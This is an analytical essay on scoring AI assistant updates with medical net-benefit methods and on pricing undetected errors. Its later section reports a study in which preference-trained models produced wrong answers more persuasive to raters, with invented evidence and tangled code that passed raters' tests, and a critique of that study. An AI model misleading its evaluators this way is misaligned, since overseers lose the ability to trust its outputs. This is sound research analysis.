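Larner (2020), in *Mini-Cog versus Codex*, applied the weighted comparison to two short dementia tests in 162 patients at a memory clinic, 44 of whom had dementia. Mini-Cog found 39 of the 44 and raised 31 false alarms, while Codex found 37 and raised 20. Codex was more accurate, classifying 83% of patients correctly against 78% for Mini-Cog. But Larner gave a false alarm a tenth of the weight of a case found, and at that weight the comparison favours Mini-Cog by 0.02, the equivalent of finding about five extra cases per 1,000 patients. Mini-Cog found two more cases but raised 11 more false alarms, so it stays ahead as long as a false alarm counts for less than 2/11, or about 0.18, of a case found.

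Multiplying the weighted comparison by the prevalence gives the difference in net benefit if the prevalence is the same for both tests. It is the same in Larner's study, because the choice of test doesn't affect whether a patient has dementia. A new version of an assistant, however, changes both the answers and how well people can check them.

In the running example, raters approve 90% of the correct answers from both models, so sensitivity doesn't change. Specificity, the share of wrong answers that raters reject, falls from 70% to 40%. The weighted comparison is then

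0 − 0.3 × *w* × (1 − π) / π

which is negative for any positive *w* and any prevalence between 0 and 1. It condemns the new model however little an undetected error costs. It would do so even if the new model were 99% accurate, because the formula has no place for a change in accuracy. The threshold rule of Vickers, Cronin and Gönen breaks down for the same reason.

The remedy is to calculate each model's net benefit with its own accuracy, then subtract the old model's net benefit from the new model's. This also separates the effect of accuracy from the effect of error detection. If raters had still caught 70% of wrong answers, the rise in accuracy alone would have raised net benefit by 0.09 + 0.03*w*, with 0.09 coming from the extra usable answers and 0.03*w* from the undetected errors that the more accurate model would have avoided. The drop in raters' ability to catch errors lowers net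 benefit by 0.09*w*. At *w* = 1.5, the gain and the loss are both 0.135, so net benefit doesn't change. With π set to the new model's accuracy, the weighted comparison measures only the loss.

Mallett and colleagues insist that evaluators judge a medical test at the prevalence found in real practice, and an AI assistant's accuracy must likewise be measured on the questions people actually ask. Suppose the experiment used hard questions, and that on the easier ones people ask at work, the old model is right 90% of the time and the new one 95%. If raters approve the same shares of each model's correct and wrong answers as in the experiment, undetected errors make up 3% of answers from both models. The new model is then better at every weight, although the break-even weight in the experiment was 1.5.

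### Which outcome counts as the condition

Treating errors as the disease and a rater's rejection as the positive result can reverse the ranking of assistants. This choice may seem more natural because the rater's job is to find mistakes.

Rousson and Zumbrunn point out that net benefit can't exceed the prevalence of the condition, and that only a perfect test reaches this maximum. If the condition is "correct", a perfect rater's net benefit rises from 0.60 with the old model to 0.70 with the new one. If the condition is "error", it falls from 0.40 to 0.30 because the new model makes fewer mistakes for the rater to find.

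The effect is just as bad with the imperfect raters in the running example. If errors are the condition being tested for, net benefit is the share of detected errors minus 1/*w* times the share of wrongly rejected answers. At *w* = 1.5, where the models are equally good, the old model scores 0.24 and the new one 0.07. The old model scores higher at every weight.

In medicine, changing the coding affects only the size of the gap between two tests. *Decision curve analysis revisited* compares a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity to one with 99% of each, when half the patients have the disease. At a threshold of 10%, its formulas give the better test a lead of 0.05 with one coding and 0.45 with the other. With assistants, the coding can also change which one ranks higher, because scoring rejections measures how much checking improves on using all of the same model's answers unchecked.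 A more accurate model does better unchecked, so checking has less to add. An office that judges its software by how many mistakes reviewers catch would have the same problem.

Rousson and Zumbrunn propose adding the two versions together to get an "overall net benefit", which doesn't depend on the coding and equals 1 for a perfect test. This works for comparing tests on the same patients, but not for comparing assistants. A perfect rater would score 1 even with an assistant that produced only nonsense, since rejecting a bad answer counts as much as approving a good one. In the running example, the new model also loses on this measure at every weight. "The answer is correct" is therefore the right condition for comparing assistants.

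### Counting faulty results

Net benefit is an average per answer, but someone responsible for an assistant may want to know how many errors will get through before anyone notices a problem. Medical laboratories have a measure for this. A faulty analyser can spoil results until someone discovers the fault, so staff run control specimens, which are samples with known values.

Yundt-Pacheco and Parvin (2008), in *The impact of QC frequency on patient results*, describe two laboratories that run the same controls every morning. One tests 100 patients a day and the other 200. If a serious fault occurs at midday, the first laboratory produces 50 faulty results before the next check and the second produces 100, although their controls are equally good at detecting it. The probability of detecting a fault doesn't capture this difference, so Yundt-Pacheco and Parvin use the expected number of unacceptable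 results that the laboratory reports because of an undetected fault:

E(*N*) = Δ*P* × *R*

Δ*P* is how much the fault raises the probability that a result is unacceptably wrong, and *R* is the average number of results reported while the fault lasts.

Suppose a laboratory holds back each batch until the control at the end of it passes. A tiny fault may last a long time but spoils few results. A large one spoils nearly every result, but the control catches it before any go out. Medium-sized faults do the most damage, because they can spoil a fair number of results and still pass the control. In one of Yundt-Pacheco and Parvin's examples, with a control every 50 patients and an allowed error of 10%, the expected number of spoiled results sent out peaks when the fault shifts results by 4.7%. The closest equivalent in an AI assistant is probably a polished wrong answer, since people tend to reject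 obvious nonsense and trivial slips do little harm.

Passing a quality test doesn't guarantee that an instrument will produce few unreliable results. Woodworth, Korpi-Steiner and colleagues (2014), in *Utilization of Assay Performance Characteristics to Estimate Hemoglobin A1c Result Reliability*, examined six certified instruments that measure long-term blood sugar. They assumed that every instrument had the same controls, run after every 100 patient tests, and an allowed error of 6%. For the worst possible fault, the expected number of unreliable results ranged from less than 1 to about 71 per 100. The instruments in clinical use, at four hospitals, had all passed their external proficiency surveys.

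For an assistant, the expected number of additional undetected errors is the rise in *u* times the number of answers people use before anyone discovers the rise. Suppose an office uses 2,000 answers a week and compares a sample with ground truth every four weeks. If an update raises *u* from 12% to 18% halfway between two checks, about 240 additional undetected errors get through before the next check, assuming that check reveals the rise. If staff like the new version and use it twice as much, the number is higher because the extra answers also contain errors. Net benefit per answer doesn't reflect the delay in discovering the rise or the increase in use.

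These counts rest on assumptions about how faults arise. Schmidt, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Precision quality control*, criticise Parvin's model for assuming that an analyser goes wrong once and then stays unchanged until someone detects the fault. Under this assumption, the calculated risk of missing faults peaked at particular control limits, although one would expect it to rise steadily as the laboratory loosened them. The peaks disappeared when they let the analyser shift again. An assistant may also change several times between two checks, so a calculation based on a single update could be misleading.

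Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. Schmidt and colleagues define risk as expected loss, the probability of each event times the loss it causes, summed over all possible events. Suppose the old model's 120 undetected errors consist of 90 minor ones, with a harm of 0.5 each, and 30 serious ones, with a harm of 10 each, for a total of 345. If the new model's 180 undetected errors consist of 165 minor and 15 serious ones, the total is 232.5, about a third less harm despite 60 more errors. The average error weight is then 2.9 for the old model and 1.3 for the new one. Using a single *w* for both models assumes that their undetected errors are equally serious on average. An experimenter can check this by having experts grade the errors.

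### How uncertain a break-even weight is

The figures in the running example are exact, but a real experiment can only estimate them from a sample. The break-even weight is especially uncertain because it is one small difference divided by another. Suppose an experimenter measured the shares in the example using a different set of 1,000 questions for each model. The 95% interval would be about 5 to 13 points for the rise in correct, approved answers and about 3 to 9 points for the rise in undetected errors. The interval for the break-even weight would be about 0.6 to 4.0, corresponding to thresholds of 37% to 80%.

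With 10,000 questions for each model, the interval would shrink to 1.1–2.0. With 200, the results would be compatible with any positive weight. Giving both models the same questions usually makes the estimate more precise, because a run of hard questions then affects both. The estimate is less certain than these figures imply if a few raters judge hundreds of answers each, because one careless rater can affect many verdicts.

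*The More the Better?* (Liu, October 2026), a study of financial review, shows how wide such intervals can be. Liu compared a single AI agent (one call to a language model) that checked credit memos against six requirements with a team of three agents, on the same model, that checked two requirements each. A program wrote the 300 memos and planted defects in them, so Liu knew the correct verdict for each of the 1,800 combinations of memo and requirement.

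Liu treats a defect as the condition. This is harmless here because both arrangements review the same memos, so the prevalence is the same. Let *H* be the share of defects that a reviewer catches, *F* the share of defect-free items that it flags, and π the share of items with a defect. With costs *w*<sub>M</sub> for a missed defect and *w*<sub>F</sub> for a false alarm, the expected cost per item is

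π(1 − *H*)*w*<sub>M</sub> + (1 − π)*Fw*<sub>F</sub>

If the team catches more defects, it is cheaper than the single agent when

*w*<sub>M</sub> / *w*<sub>F</sub> > (Δ*F* / Δ*H*) × (1 − π) / π

This inverts the rule of Vickers, Cronin and Gönen. With the model Qwen3.5 27B, the team caught 83.4% of the defects and flagged 7.6% of the defect-free items, compared with 79.2% and 4.7% for the single agent. In Liu's memos, 37% of the items had a defect, and the team was worth using if a miss was more than about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. Defects are much rarer in practice. If 2% of items had a defect, 10,000 items would contain 200 defects. The team would catch about eight more of them than the single agent, but raise about 280 more false alarms. The break-even point would then be 34 false alarms per miss, with a 95% interval from 10 to 134. A company that considered a miss as bad as 50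 false alarms couldn't tell from this whether to use the team.

Even that interval leaves out some uncertainty. Liu ran each arrangement once, so the interval doesn't cover variation between whole runs, and it assumes that error rates stay the same when defects are rare. The result also depended on the prompt, which in the main experiment told the models to decide each requirement once and not return to it. Liu also ran 100 memos without this instruction. On those memos, the team's gain in defects caught with Qwen3.5 27B fell to 0.4 points, with an interval that included zero, while its extra false alarms rose to 12 points. Because these data don't establish any gain, a break-even cost calculated from them would mean little.

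Liu's calculation of break-even weights was exploratory, not one of the predictions fixed in advance, and it compared only two options. Even a precise break-even weight between two options can't show whether a third is better than both. When Liu added versions in which the single agent reviewed each memo three times, the team was never the best choice at a 2% defect share, for any weighting of a miss from 1 to 200 false alarms. Flagging an item when at least two of the three reviews flagged it was best up to about 15 to 55 false alarms per miss, depending on the model. Above that, flagging an item when any of the three did was best.

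### Whether net benefit needs significance tests

Statisticians disagree about what to do with such wide intervals. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023) argue against requiring a statistically significant difference in net benefit before adopting a model. They compare the decision to choosing a bus route to the station. If one route is on time for 70% of trips and an otherwise similar route for 67%, a traveller should take the first, even though the difference is far from significant. The traveller has to choose one and would miss the train by waiting for better data.

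They also calculate how large a study would need to be to show a statistically significant benefit. In a made-up study of 600 men, a risk model had a net benefit of 0.1674 at a threshold of 10%, compared with 0.1574 for biopsying everyone. That difference is equivalent to nine fewer biopsies per 100 men with no additional missed cancers, but its *p*-value was 0.058, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. A study would need four or five times as many men to have a reasonable chance of a significant result at that threshold, and about 12,000 men at a threshold of 7.5%. At 5%, even 250,000 would probably not be enough. Doctors who waited for a significant result would meanwhile keep doing biopsies that the model could have prevented.

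Other statisticians want intervals in the results. Kerr and colleagues, whom the 2023 paper quotes, argue that policymakers need some measure of uncertainty, especially when the current policy is to treat nobody. Marsh and colleagues argue that intervals help show whether a new marker deserves further research. Vickers and his co-authors reply that nobody has explained how a given interval should change a decision. They accept that uncertainty may justify collecting more data, and suggest reporting the probability that each option is best or estimating what further research would be worth.

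Both suggestions work in the running example. For a user with an error weight of 3, the experiment with 1,000 separate questions for each model gives the old model a lead of 0.09 in net benefit, with a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.21. The difference is not statistically significant, but if nothing else is known about the two models, there is roughly a 93% probability that the old one is better for this user. Knowing for certain which is better would be worth, on average, about two correct answers per 1,000 used. That would hardly justify another experiment for an office that uses a few thousand answers a year. For a company that uses a million, it comes to about 2,000 correct answers, which might well justify one.

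The bus comparison fits assistants less well in one respect. A doctor with a patient in the room can't wait for the next paper, whereas a company can often keep the old version for another month while it checks more answers. The effort of relearning when to trust the assistant also counts, and may justify keeping the old version when the new one has a small and uncertain lead. But if the new version is in fact better, the company loses some of its benefits with each month of delay.

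## How costly an undetected error is

In the calculations so far, the user supplies the error weight, *w*, and compares it with the break-even weight, which is 1.5 in the running example. To estimate *w*, a user has to know what happens after someone approves a wrong answer. Researchers have estimated the harm of comparable mistakes by asking people what they would give up to avoid one, and by adding up what past mistakes cost.

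### What goes into the weight

An approved wrong answer does harm when somebody acts on it. If somebody discovers the mistake later, repairing it usually costs more than it would have at the start, because other work may already depend on it. And if a developer trains the next model on people's verdicts, the approval rewards the error itself and makes similar errors more likely. Together these give

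*w* = (*h* + *qr* + *t*) / *v*

where *h* is the average harm from acting on the answer, *q* the probability that someone discovers the error later, *r* the cost of repairing it then, *t* the cost of the future errors that the approval encourages, and *v* the value of a correct, approved answer.

Suppose a correct piece of code saves a programmer one hour. An undetected bug does two hours' worth of damage on average, and half of these bugs are discovered later and take four hours to trace and fix. If nobody trains a model on this programmer's verdicts, *w* is (2 + 0.5 × 4) / 1 = 4. A bug that the programmer catches at once takes 12 minutes to fix, so *d*, the weight of a detected error, is 0.2. With this value of *d*, the break-even weight in the running example is about 2. Because *w* is higher than that, this programmer should keep the old model.

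Repairing harm after the fact can be slow and expensive. *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. On average, five years passed between the injury and the end of the claim. For every dollar of compensation, another 54 cents went to lawyers, experts, courts and other administrative costs.

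The training term, *t*, matters only when verdicts feed back into training, as ChatGPT users' thumbs-up ratings did before the GPT-4o update. One approval barely changes a model, but the change affects everyone who uses it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer trains on 100,000 verdicts, that 12,000 of them approve wrong answers, and that these 12,000 raise the next model's share of undetected errors by one percentage point. If people check ten million of that model's answers, they will miss 100,000 more errors, about eight for each mistaken approval. In this example, a mistaken approval does far more damage in training than it would at work. Someone comparing two finished models can leave *t* out, unless their own ratings go back to the developer.

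The cost of a detected error, *d*, is the cost of replacing the answer. In *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025), a language model writes rules for spotting attacks and a program checks their syntax. If a rule fails, the model tries again, so the total cost is the price of one attempt times the number of attempts. If half of all attempts pass and each costs 10 cents, a valid rule costs 20 cents on average. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, object to the reasoning behind such figures. A model that gets half of all questions right won't necessarily get a particular hard question right on the second try. It may fail every time, and then a person has to do the job, so *d* can be much higher than the price of a retry. The cost of reading answers is subtracted separately from the net benefit, so it isn't included in *d* or *w*.

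### What people say they would trade

In a discrete choice experiment, participants choose repeatedly between two options with stated differences, and researchers infer how much of one advantage people would give up for another. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2013) used this method to study CT colonography, a scan that screens the bowel for cancer and for polyps, growths that can become cancerous. It analysed the choices of 50 professionals and of 72 patients over 55 who were at the hospital for unrelated scans.

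Participants chose between a standard scan, which found 85% of cancers and cleared 95% of people without cancer, and an "enhanced" scan, which found 95% of cancers but raised more false alarms. Among 5,000 people, ten of whom have cancer, the enhanced scan would find one more case. The researchers lowered its specificity step by step, down to 10%, which produced up to 4,250 extra false alarms. Participants knew that each false alarm led to an unnecessary colonoscopy, which perforates the bowel in about one case in 500. A parallel set of questions covered polyps, which a quarter of people have.

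| Median number of extra false positives accepted | Per extra cancer found | Per extra polyp found |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,250 | 22 |
| Professionals | 1,250 | 6 |
| Both groups, weighted equally | 2,250 | 6 |

At the stated risk, 2,250 extra colonoscopies would cause four or five bowel perforations. Participants still thought finding one more cancer was worth it. A quarter of them, 27 patients and three professionals, wanted the more sensitive scan however many false alarms it raised.

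These figures are imprecise. The patients' figure of 4,250 was the highest the scale allowed, so their true answer may be higher. Of the 47 people who at first accepted even the worst cancer scan, 16 changed their minds after seeing extra slides that stressed the possible harms. The figure of 6 for polyps seems to be calculated as if all 5,000 people were free of polyps. Only 3,750 are, which gives a figure of 4.5.

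Most of the gap between cancer and polyps also comes from prevalence. Ten more points of sensitivity means finding one extra cancer per 5,000 people, but 125 extra people with polyps. For that gain, participants gave up 45 points of specificity for cancer and 15 for polyps, only a threefold difference. Boone and colleagues also asked what people would pay for the same gain with no loss of specificity. The median was £201–500 for cancer and £101–200 for polyps, or £1 million to £2.5 million per extra cancer found but only £4,000 to £8,000 per extra person found with polyps. People seem to have responded mainly to the ten-point gain and much less to how many patients it would help, although the researchers showed them both. If cancer had been ten times as common and participants had still given up 45 points, the headline figure would have been about 220.

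For AI assistants, the method is more useful than the figure of 2,250. The figure should not be carried over because the dangerous mistake for an assistant is a false positive (an approved wrong answer), not a missed case. Taken literally, 2,250 acceptable false positives per extra true positive would make *w* equal to 1/2,250, as if undetected errors hardly mattered. Matching the mistakes by seriousness instead, with a missed cancer as the undetected error and a needless colonoscopy as the wrongly rejected answer, would make *w* equal to 2,250.

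Choice experiments on medical AI give mixed results. Lin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Medical Staff and Resident Preferences for Using Deep Learning*, asked 39 medical staff and 318 residents in Shanghai about eye screening. Raising the overdiagnosis rate from zero to 10% put staff off as much as charging each resident 40 yuan, about six dollars. Missed diagnoses, at rates of up to 20%, had no significant effect on their choices. Neither kind of error significantly affected the residents' choices, but they strongly disliked screening without a doctor. This doesn't prove that either group was indifferent to missed disease. The staff sample was small, and the analysis dropped every attribute without a significant effect, so it produced no weight for a missed diagnosis. By contrast, women interviewed in Sweden for *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* wanted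 the AI set to high sensitivity, even if that meant more false alarms.

*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of this kind, covering 30 uses of AI. Effectiveness mattered most in 17 of the 30. In some studies, people would pay an extra $0.08 to $0.26 for each percentage point of diagnostic accuracy, which implies only $8 to $26 to avoid one wrong diagnosis. One reason for caution is that an attribute looks more important when the options differ more on it. In one study, accuracy ranged from 60% to 100%, while the wait for a diagnosis was at most 30 minutes. All the choices were also hypothetical, and none of the studies checked them against what people actually do.

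### A price from malpractice claims

The cost of an error can be estimated from records of real losses, without relying on hypothetical choices, but few organisations have such records. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), for example, simply assumes that a wrong customer-service reply costs $50 when it reaches the customer. Zellinger and Thomson tried to derive the price of an error from data, using medical diagnosis as their example. They define this price as the most that the organisation using the model would pay to avoid one error.

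They start from the cost of a malpractice suit, which they round to $500,000, and multiply it by the probability that a diagnostic error leads to one. No one records that probability directly, so they use Bayes' theorem to get it from the share of lawsuits that involve an error:

P(lawsuit | error) = P(error | lawsuit) × P(lawsuit) / P(error)

A doctor faces a claim roughly every 13.5 years and makes about 100,000 diagnoses in that time, so the chance of a lawsuit per diagnosis is 1 in 100,000. About two thirds of lawsuits involve a genuine error, and Zellinger and Thomson assume that 1 diagnosis in 100 is wrong. That gives one lawsuit for every 1,500 errors, or $333 per error ($500,000 / 1,500). Their text, however, gives the estimate as "about $1,000" and later as $100 to $1,000.

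Their two main inputs cover different sets of claims. The $500,000 comes from Studdert and colleagues, whose average of $485,348 covers only claims that ended in a payment. The rate of one claim every 13.5 years comes from *Malpractice Risk According to Physician Specialty* (Jena, Seabury and colleagues, 2011), which found that 7.4% of doctors face a claim each year but only 1.6% have one that leads to a payment. Counting only paid claims cuts the price to $72. Defending a claim, paid or unpaid, cost $52,521 on average, which would add about $35. But only 30% of Studdert's claims concern a missed or delayed diagnosis, while others involve surgery, childbirth and medication.

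All these corrections count only the cost of lawsuits. Most patients injured by negligence never sue, as Studdert and colleagues note, and the formula assigns no cost to their injuries. *Framing diagnostic error* cites an estimate by Newman-Toker and colleagues that 5.7% of emergency visits in the United States involve a diagnostic error and that 0.3% of patients suffer serious, preventable harm as a result. There is therefore about one serious harm for every 19 errors, compared with one lawsuit for every 1,500. If each serious harm were valued at the average payout, an error would cost about $26,000.

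| What the price counts | Price per diagnostic error | *w*, if a correct answer is worth $20 |
|---|---|---|
| All claims, as in the published formula | $333 | 17 |
| Only claims that led to a payment | $72 | 3.6 |
| Only paid claims about diagnosis | $21 | 1.1 |
| Every serious harm, at the average payout | $26,000 | 1,300 |

The last column is based on a correct answer saving $20 of a doctor's time. In the running example, the new model is better only at the $21 price. At $72 the old model is better, and at the two highest prices neither is worth using. The estimates are rough, and emergency patients are not typical, but the thousandfold spread comes mostly from deciding whose losses to count. The formula may give a fair idea of a hospital's legal exposure, but it is a very poor guide to the harm to patients.

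Zellinger and Thomson also assign the same cost to every error, whether or not anyone catches it. In the terms used here, the average cost of an error is *fw* + (1 − *f*)*d*, where *f* is the false-positive rate. With *w* at 3 and *d* at 0.2, the average is 1.04 for the old model in the example and 1.88 for the new one. A fixed cost per error leaves out this difference, even though it is what makes the two models hard to compare.

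### Objections to a single weight

People disagree about the weight even for the same task. Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, asked 802 Australians eligible for breast screening to choose between ways of using AI. Their choices fell into three patterns: 40% cared most about the AI's accuracy, 42% were strongly against AI, and 18% were concerned about it. An average weight for accuracy would describe few of them well.

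Researchers usually respond by giving results for a range of weights, or by giving the break-even weight so that readers can compare it with their own. Doornkamp, de Wreede and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding treatment decisions in early breast cancer*, used a range to compare two genetic tests that help doctors decide who needs chemotherapy. Recent guidelines set no threshold for treatment, so the team assumed that chemotherapy was worthwhile if it took at least five percentage points off a woman's ten-year risk of the cancer spreading or killing her. They then varied this threshold from 0 to 20 points to reflect different patients' preferences. OncotypeDX did slightly better than MammaPrint at every threshold, although the interval for the difference included zero. *Clinical setting-dependent diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence and store-and-forward diabetic retinopathy screening*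 uses no monetary values and instead counts each missed case as equal to 10 false alarms, then 20.

A range for the cost of an error is often enough to choose between models. When Zellinger and Thomson compared 2025 models on hard mathematics questions, the slower and more expensive "reasoning" models were worth their price once an error cost more than $0.20. (The abstract gives $0.01.) Every price in the malpractice table is far above that, so a hospital facing a similar choice wouldn't need to know which price was right. It would need to know if it were choosing between the two models in the running example.

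A range doesn't settle whose weight should count. A price based on what the company choosing the assistant would pay leaves out costs that fall on others. Boone and colleagues ask the same question about screening, where professionals understand the tests better but the public undergoes them and pays for them. If a new scan raised 2,000 extra false alarms for each extra cancer it found, the median professional in their experiment would turn it down and the median patient would want it. A break-even weight shows that the two groups disagree about values and not about how well the scan works, but someone still has to decide whose values to use.

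Weights also change with the task. In the review by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy and other aspects of performance came first in six of seven diagnostic uses, while ease of use came first in four of seven decision-support uses. Zellinger and Thomson suggest valuing an error at more than $100 in a hospital's notes and perhaps $1 in an online shop's search results. A developer whose assistant serves both should report undetected errors separately for each use, because one overall figure would let a gain in shopping searches offset a loss in medical notes.

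Another difficulty is that cost records contain only errors that somebody eventually found. Errors that stay hidden may be milder, because people don't look hard for errors that change nothing, or more serious, because nobody has stopped the damage. How severe errors appear depends heavily on how investigators find them. In the lawsuits Studdert studied, 80% of claims involved significant or major disability or death. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reviewed the cases of 347 hospital patients, whether or not anyone had complained, and found diagnostic errors in 52. Nine of the 52 suffered no harm, eight minor harm, 30 moderate harm and only five major harm. For an assistant, the safest basis for estimating severity is to have experts grade the errors that people missed in the rating experiment.

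Grading harms by severity also helps answer the objection that an average hides rare catastrophes. If a minor harm has a weight of 0.1, a moderate one 1 and a major one 100, the average for the 52 patients is about 10, and the five with major harm account for 94% of the total. With so few cases, the true share of major harm could be from 4% to 21%, so the average could easily be half or twice as large.

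Solving the break-even calculation for only the weight of the worst class can avoid much of this uncertainty. Suppose the 60 extra undetected errors in the running example had the same mix of severity as the hospital's errors. If the minor and moderate weights stay the same, the two models are equally good when a major harm is about nine times as bad as a correct answer is good. Few people could say whether a major harm should have a weight of 100 or 1,000, but nearly everyone would put it above nine, which is enough to choose the old model.

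This works only if the experiment contains some of the worst errors. If none of the new model's 180 undetected errors were catastrophic, the true share of catastrophes could still be as high as 1.7%. At a weight of 1,000 each, catastrophes could then raise the average error weight by as much as 17, far more than the break-even weight of 1.5. Larger random samples would reduce this uncertainty only slowly, so a company that fears such errors would do better to test the model on the tasks where they could happen.

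## Rater experiments before and after training

An error weight is only useful alongside a measurement of how many usable answers and undetected errors a new version adds or removes. The most direct method is to have people rate a model's answers from before and after further training. This is expensive, and few teams have done it. Wen and colleagues needed 150 hours of human checking for a study in which accuracy hardly changed. In two other studies accuracy rose, but the answers became harder to check or wrong answers became more common. Those two studies are closer to the choice a company faces with a new version.

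### Preference training with almost no gain in accuracy

Wen and colleagues used two open models, Llama-2-7B for questions about long passages and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming problems. Both had seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, so the results provide little evidence about how often today's assistants mislead people. The team first trained both models to imitate example answers, which produced the "before" versions, and then applied preference training.

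Each question about a passage had two options, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The team ran this training twice, once with a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on such arguments, and once with a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers.

The team had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so it instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in its set. It chose this rule because raters in a pilot had mostly checked programs by running their own simple tests, an average of 2.4 per program. The rule's correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation between raters (0.63) and higher than the correlation between true correctness and raters' verdicts (0.49).

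Raters then judged answers to 250 questions per task. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes for each passage question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. As before, "unsure" counted as a rejection.

| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, *A* | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
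| Rater error rate, *e* | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate, *f* (both versions wrong) | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Undetected errors, *u*, if accuracy is flat | +10.8 points | +8.4 points | +14.4 points |
| Break-even weight if accuracy is flat | none | 0.12 | about 0 |
| Break-even weight if accuracy rose 2 points | none | 0.27 | 0.07 |

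The last three rows are calculated from the published rates. Because *f* covers only questions that both versions got wrong, *u* has to be calculated from the identity. The identity works here because Wen and colleagues reweighted accuracy, approval and rater error to represent all the questions. The rise in *u* is the rise in *e* plus the rise in *A*, minus any gain in accuracy, all divided by two. "None" means the old version is better at every weight.

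Wen and colleagues report that accuracy barely increased. At a weight of 1, net benefit equals accuracy minus the rater error rate, so for the training to break even, accuracy would have had to rise as much as rater error did, which was 15.6, 7.4 and 14.4 points in the three setups. At higher weights, it would have had to rise more. The training was therefore a loss at almost any weight, and the experiment doesn't show a real trade-off between accuracy and undetected errors.

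Adding a penalty *d* for detected errors changes this result only slightly. With flat accuracy and the general reward, the break-even weight for an undetected error is *d* + 0.12, so the trained version is better only if undetected errors are weighted at most slightly more than detected ones.

With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time. They approved more wrong answers and also rejected more correct ones. If accuracy did not change, the increase in rejected correct answers was about 4.8 percentage points of all answers. Some of those rejections presumably came from raters who answered "unsure".

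### How the errors got past the raters

The error rate rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, though only ten people rated programs. The increase was therefore too widespread to be explained by a few gullible raters. Raters also didn't try less hard on the trained version. They used the full three minutes on passages from both versions, and on programs they spent slightly longer on the trained version (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

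The wrong answers changed after training. When answering questions about passages, both versions invented evidence, but the earlier version's evidence was often irrelevant, or its argument began by defending one option and ended up defending the other. The trained version argued more consistently, and its invented statistics and selected quotations fitted its answer. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. They also had fewer of the typical mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

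In one case, the earlier version's program passed 58.1% of the official tests, but the rater rejected it because the code was laid out clearly enough for them to notice a missing condition. The trained version's program for the same problem passed 32.6%. The rater couldn't follow the code, so they wrote three tests instead and approved the program when it passed them all.

Raters also stated their confidence, which shows the effect of accepting only answers they were certain about. On passages, raters approved more of the trained version's wrong answers with 100% confidence, so requiring certainty wouldn't have prevented the increase in mistaken approvals. On programs, the additional mistaken approvals were mainly at 75% confidence, so requiring certainty would have avoided many of them.

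The payments may also have encouraged those hesitant approvals. A programming rater earned $2 for "unsure", $2 for a wrong verdict at 75% confidence and $4 for a right one at that confidence. A rater with no idea could therefore guess without losing money, whereas a programmer at work might leave the code alone. Screening probably had the opposite effect, because the team dropped ten of the 45 people it had hired for the passage task, particularly those who blindly agreed with the model. Ordinary users aren't screened this way.

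### A control run that rewarded correctness

Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a perfect reward, to find out whether the imperfect one was the cause. An answer about a passage earned the reward only if it was correct, and a program only if it passed every test. Raters judged answers to a random 160 of the 250 questions. This time accuracy rose, the false-positive rate rose far less than in the main experiment, and approval rose slightly or fell.

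The paper's text describes these changes without giving the rates, so it doesn't provide a break-even weight. But because *u* − *m* = *A* − *a*, if accuracy rises and approval doesn't, there must be fewer undetected errors, more wrongly rejected answers, or both.

On the passage task, wrongly rejected answers probably accounted for much of the change. The reward depended only on the chosen option, so training did not encourage good explanations, and the model's unconvincing arguments led many raters to answer "unsure". Users get little from a correct answer that they don't believe. The change on the programming task looks more like a plain improvement, since raters became more confident and their confidence matched the truth better.

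The control run suggests that the errors became more convincing because training rewarded what people approve, not simply because the model was trained further. It doesn't show that preference training usually has this effect. That conclusion would also require the main experiment to resemble ordinary practice.

### The dispute over truncated stories

It did not, according to *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll in the 2026 ICLR blog track. ICLR had published the original paper a year earlier. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had wanted to build on the study and noticed that their copies of the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. The starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time.

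They read the code and found that it cut the stories off after a few hundred tokens (word fragments), although the passages average about 5,000. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the story. A model trained this way can learn to give more convincing answers but not more accurate ones.

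This would also limit the control run. If it used the same shortened stories, the model could work out the answers to about 14% of the questions and would have to guess the rest. Its accuracy would then be about 57% at best, unless the wording of the questions revealed some of the answers.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward. They gave the full story to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas they read the original result as a slight fall from about 52% to about 50%. When they restored the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on both the shortened stories and other parts of the older setup.

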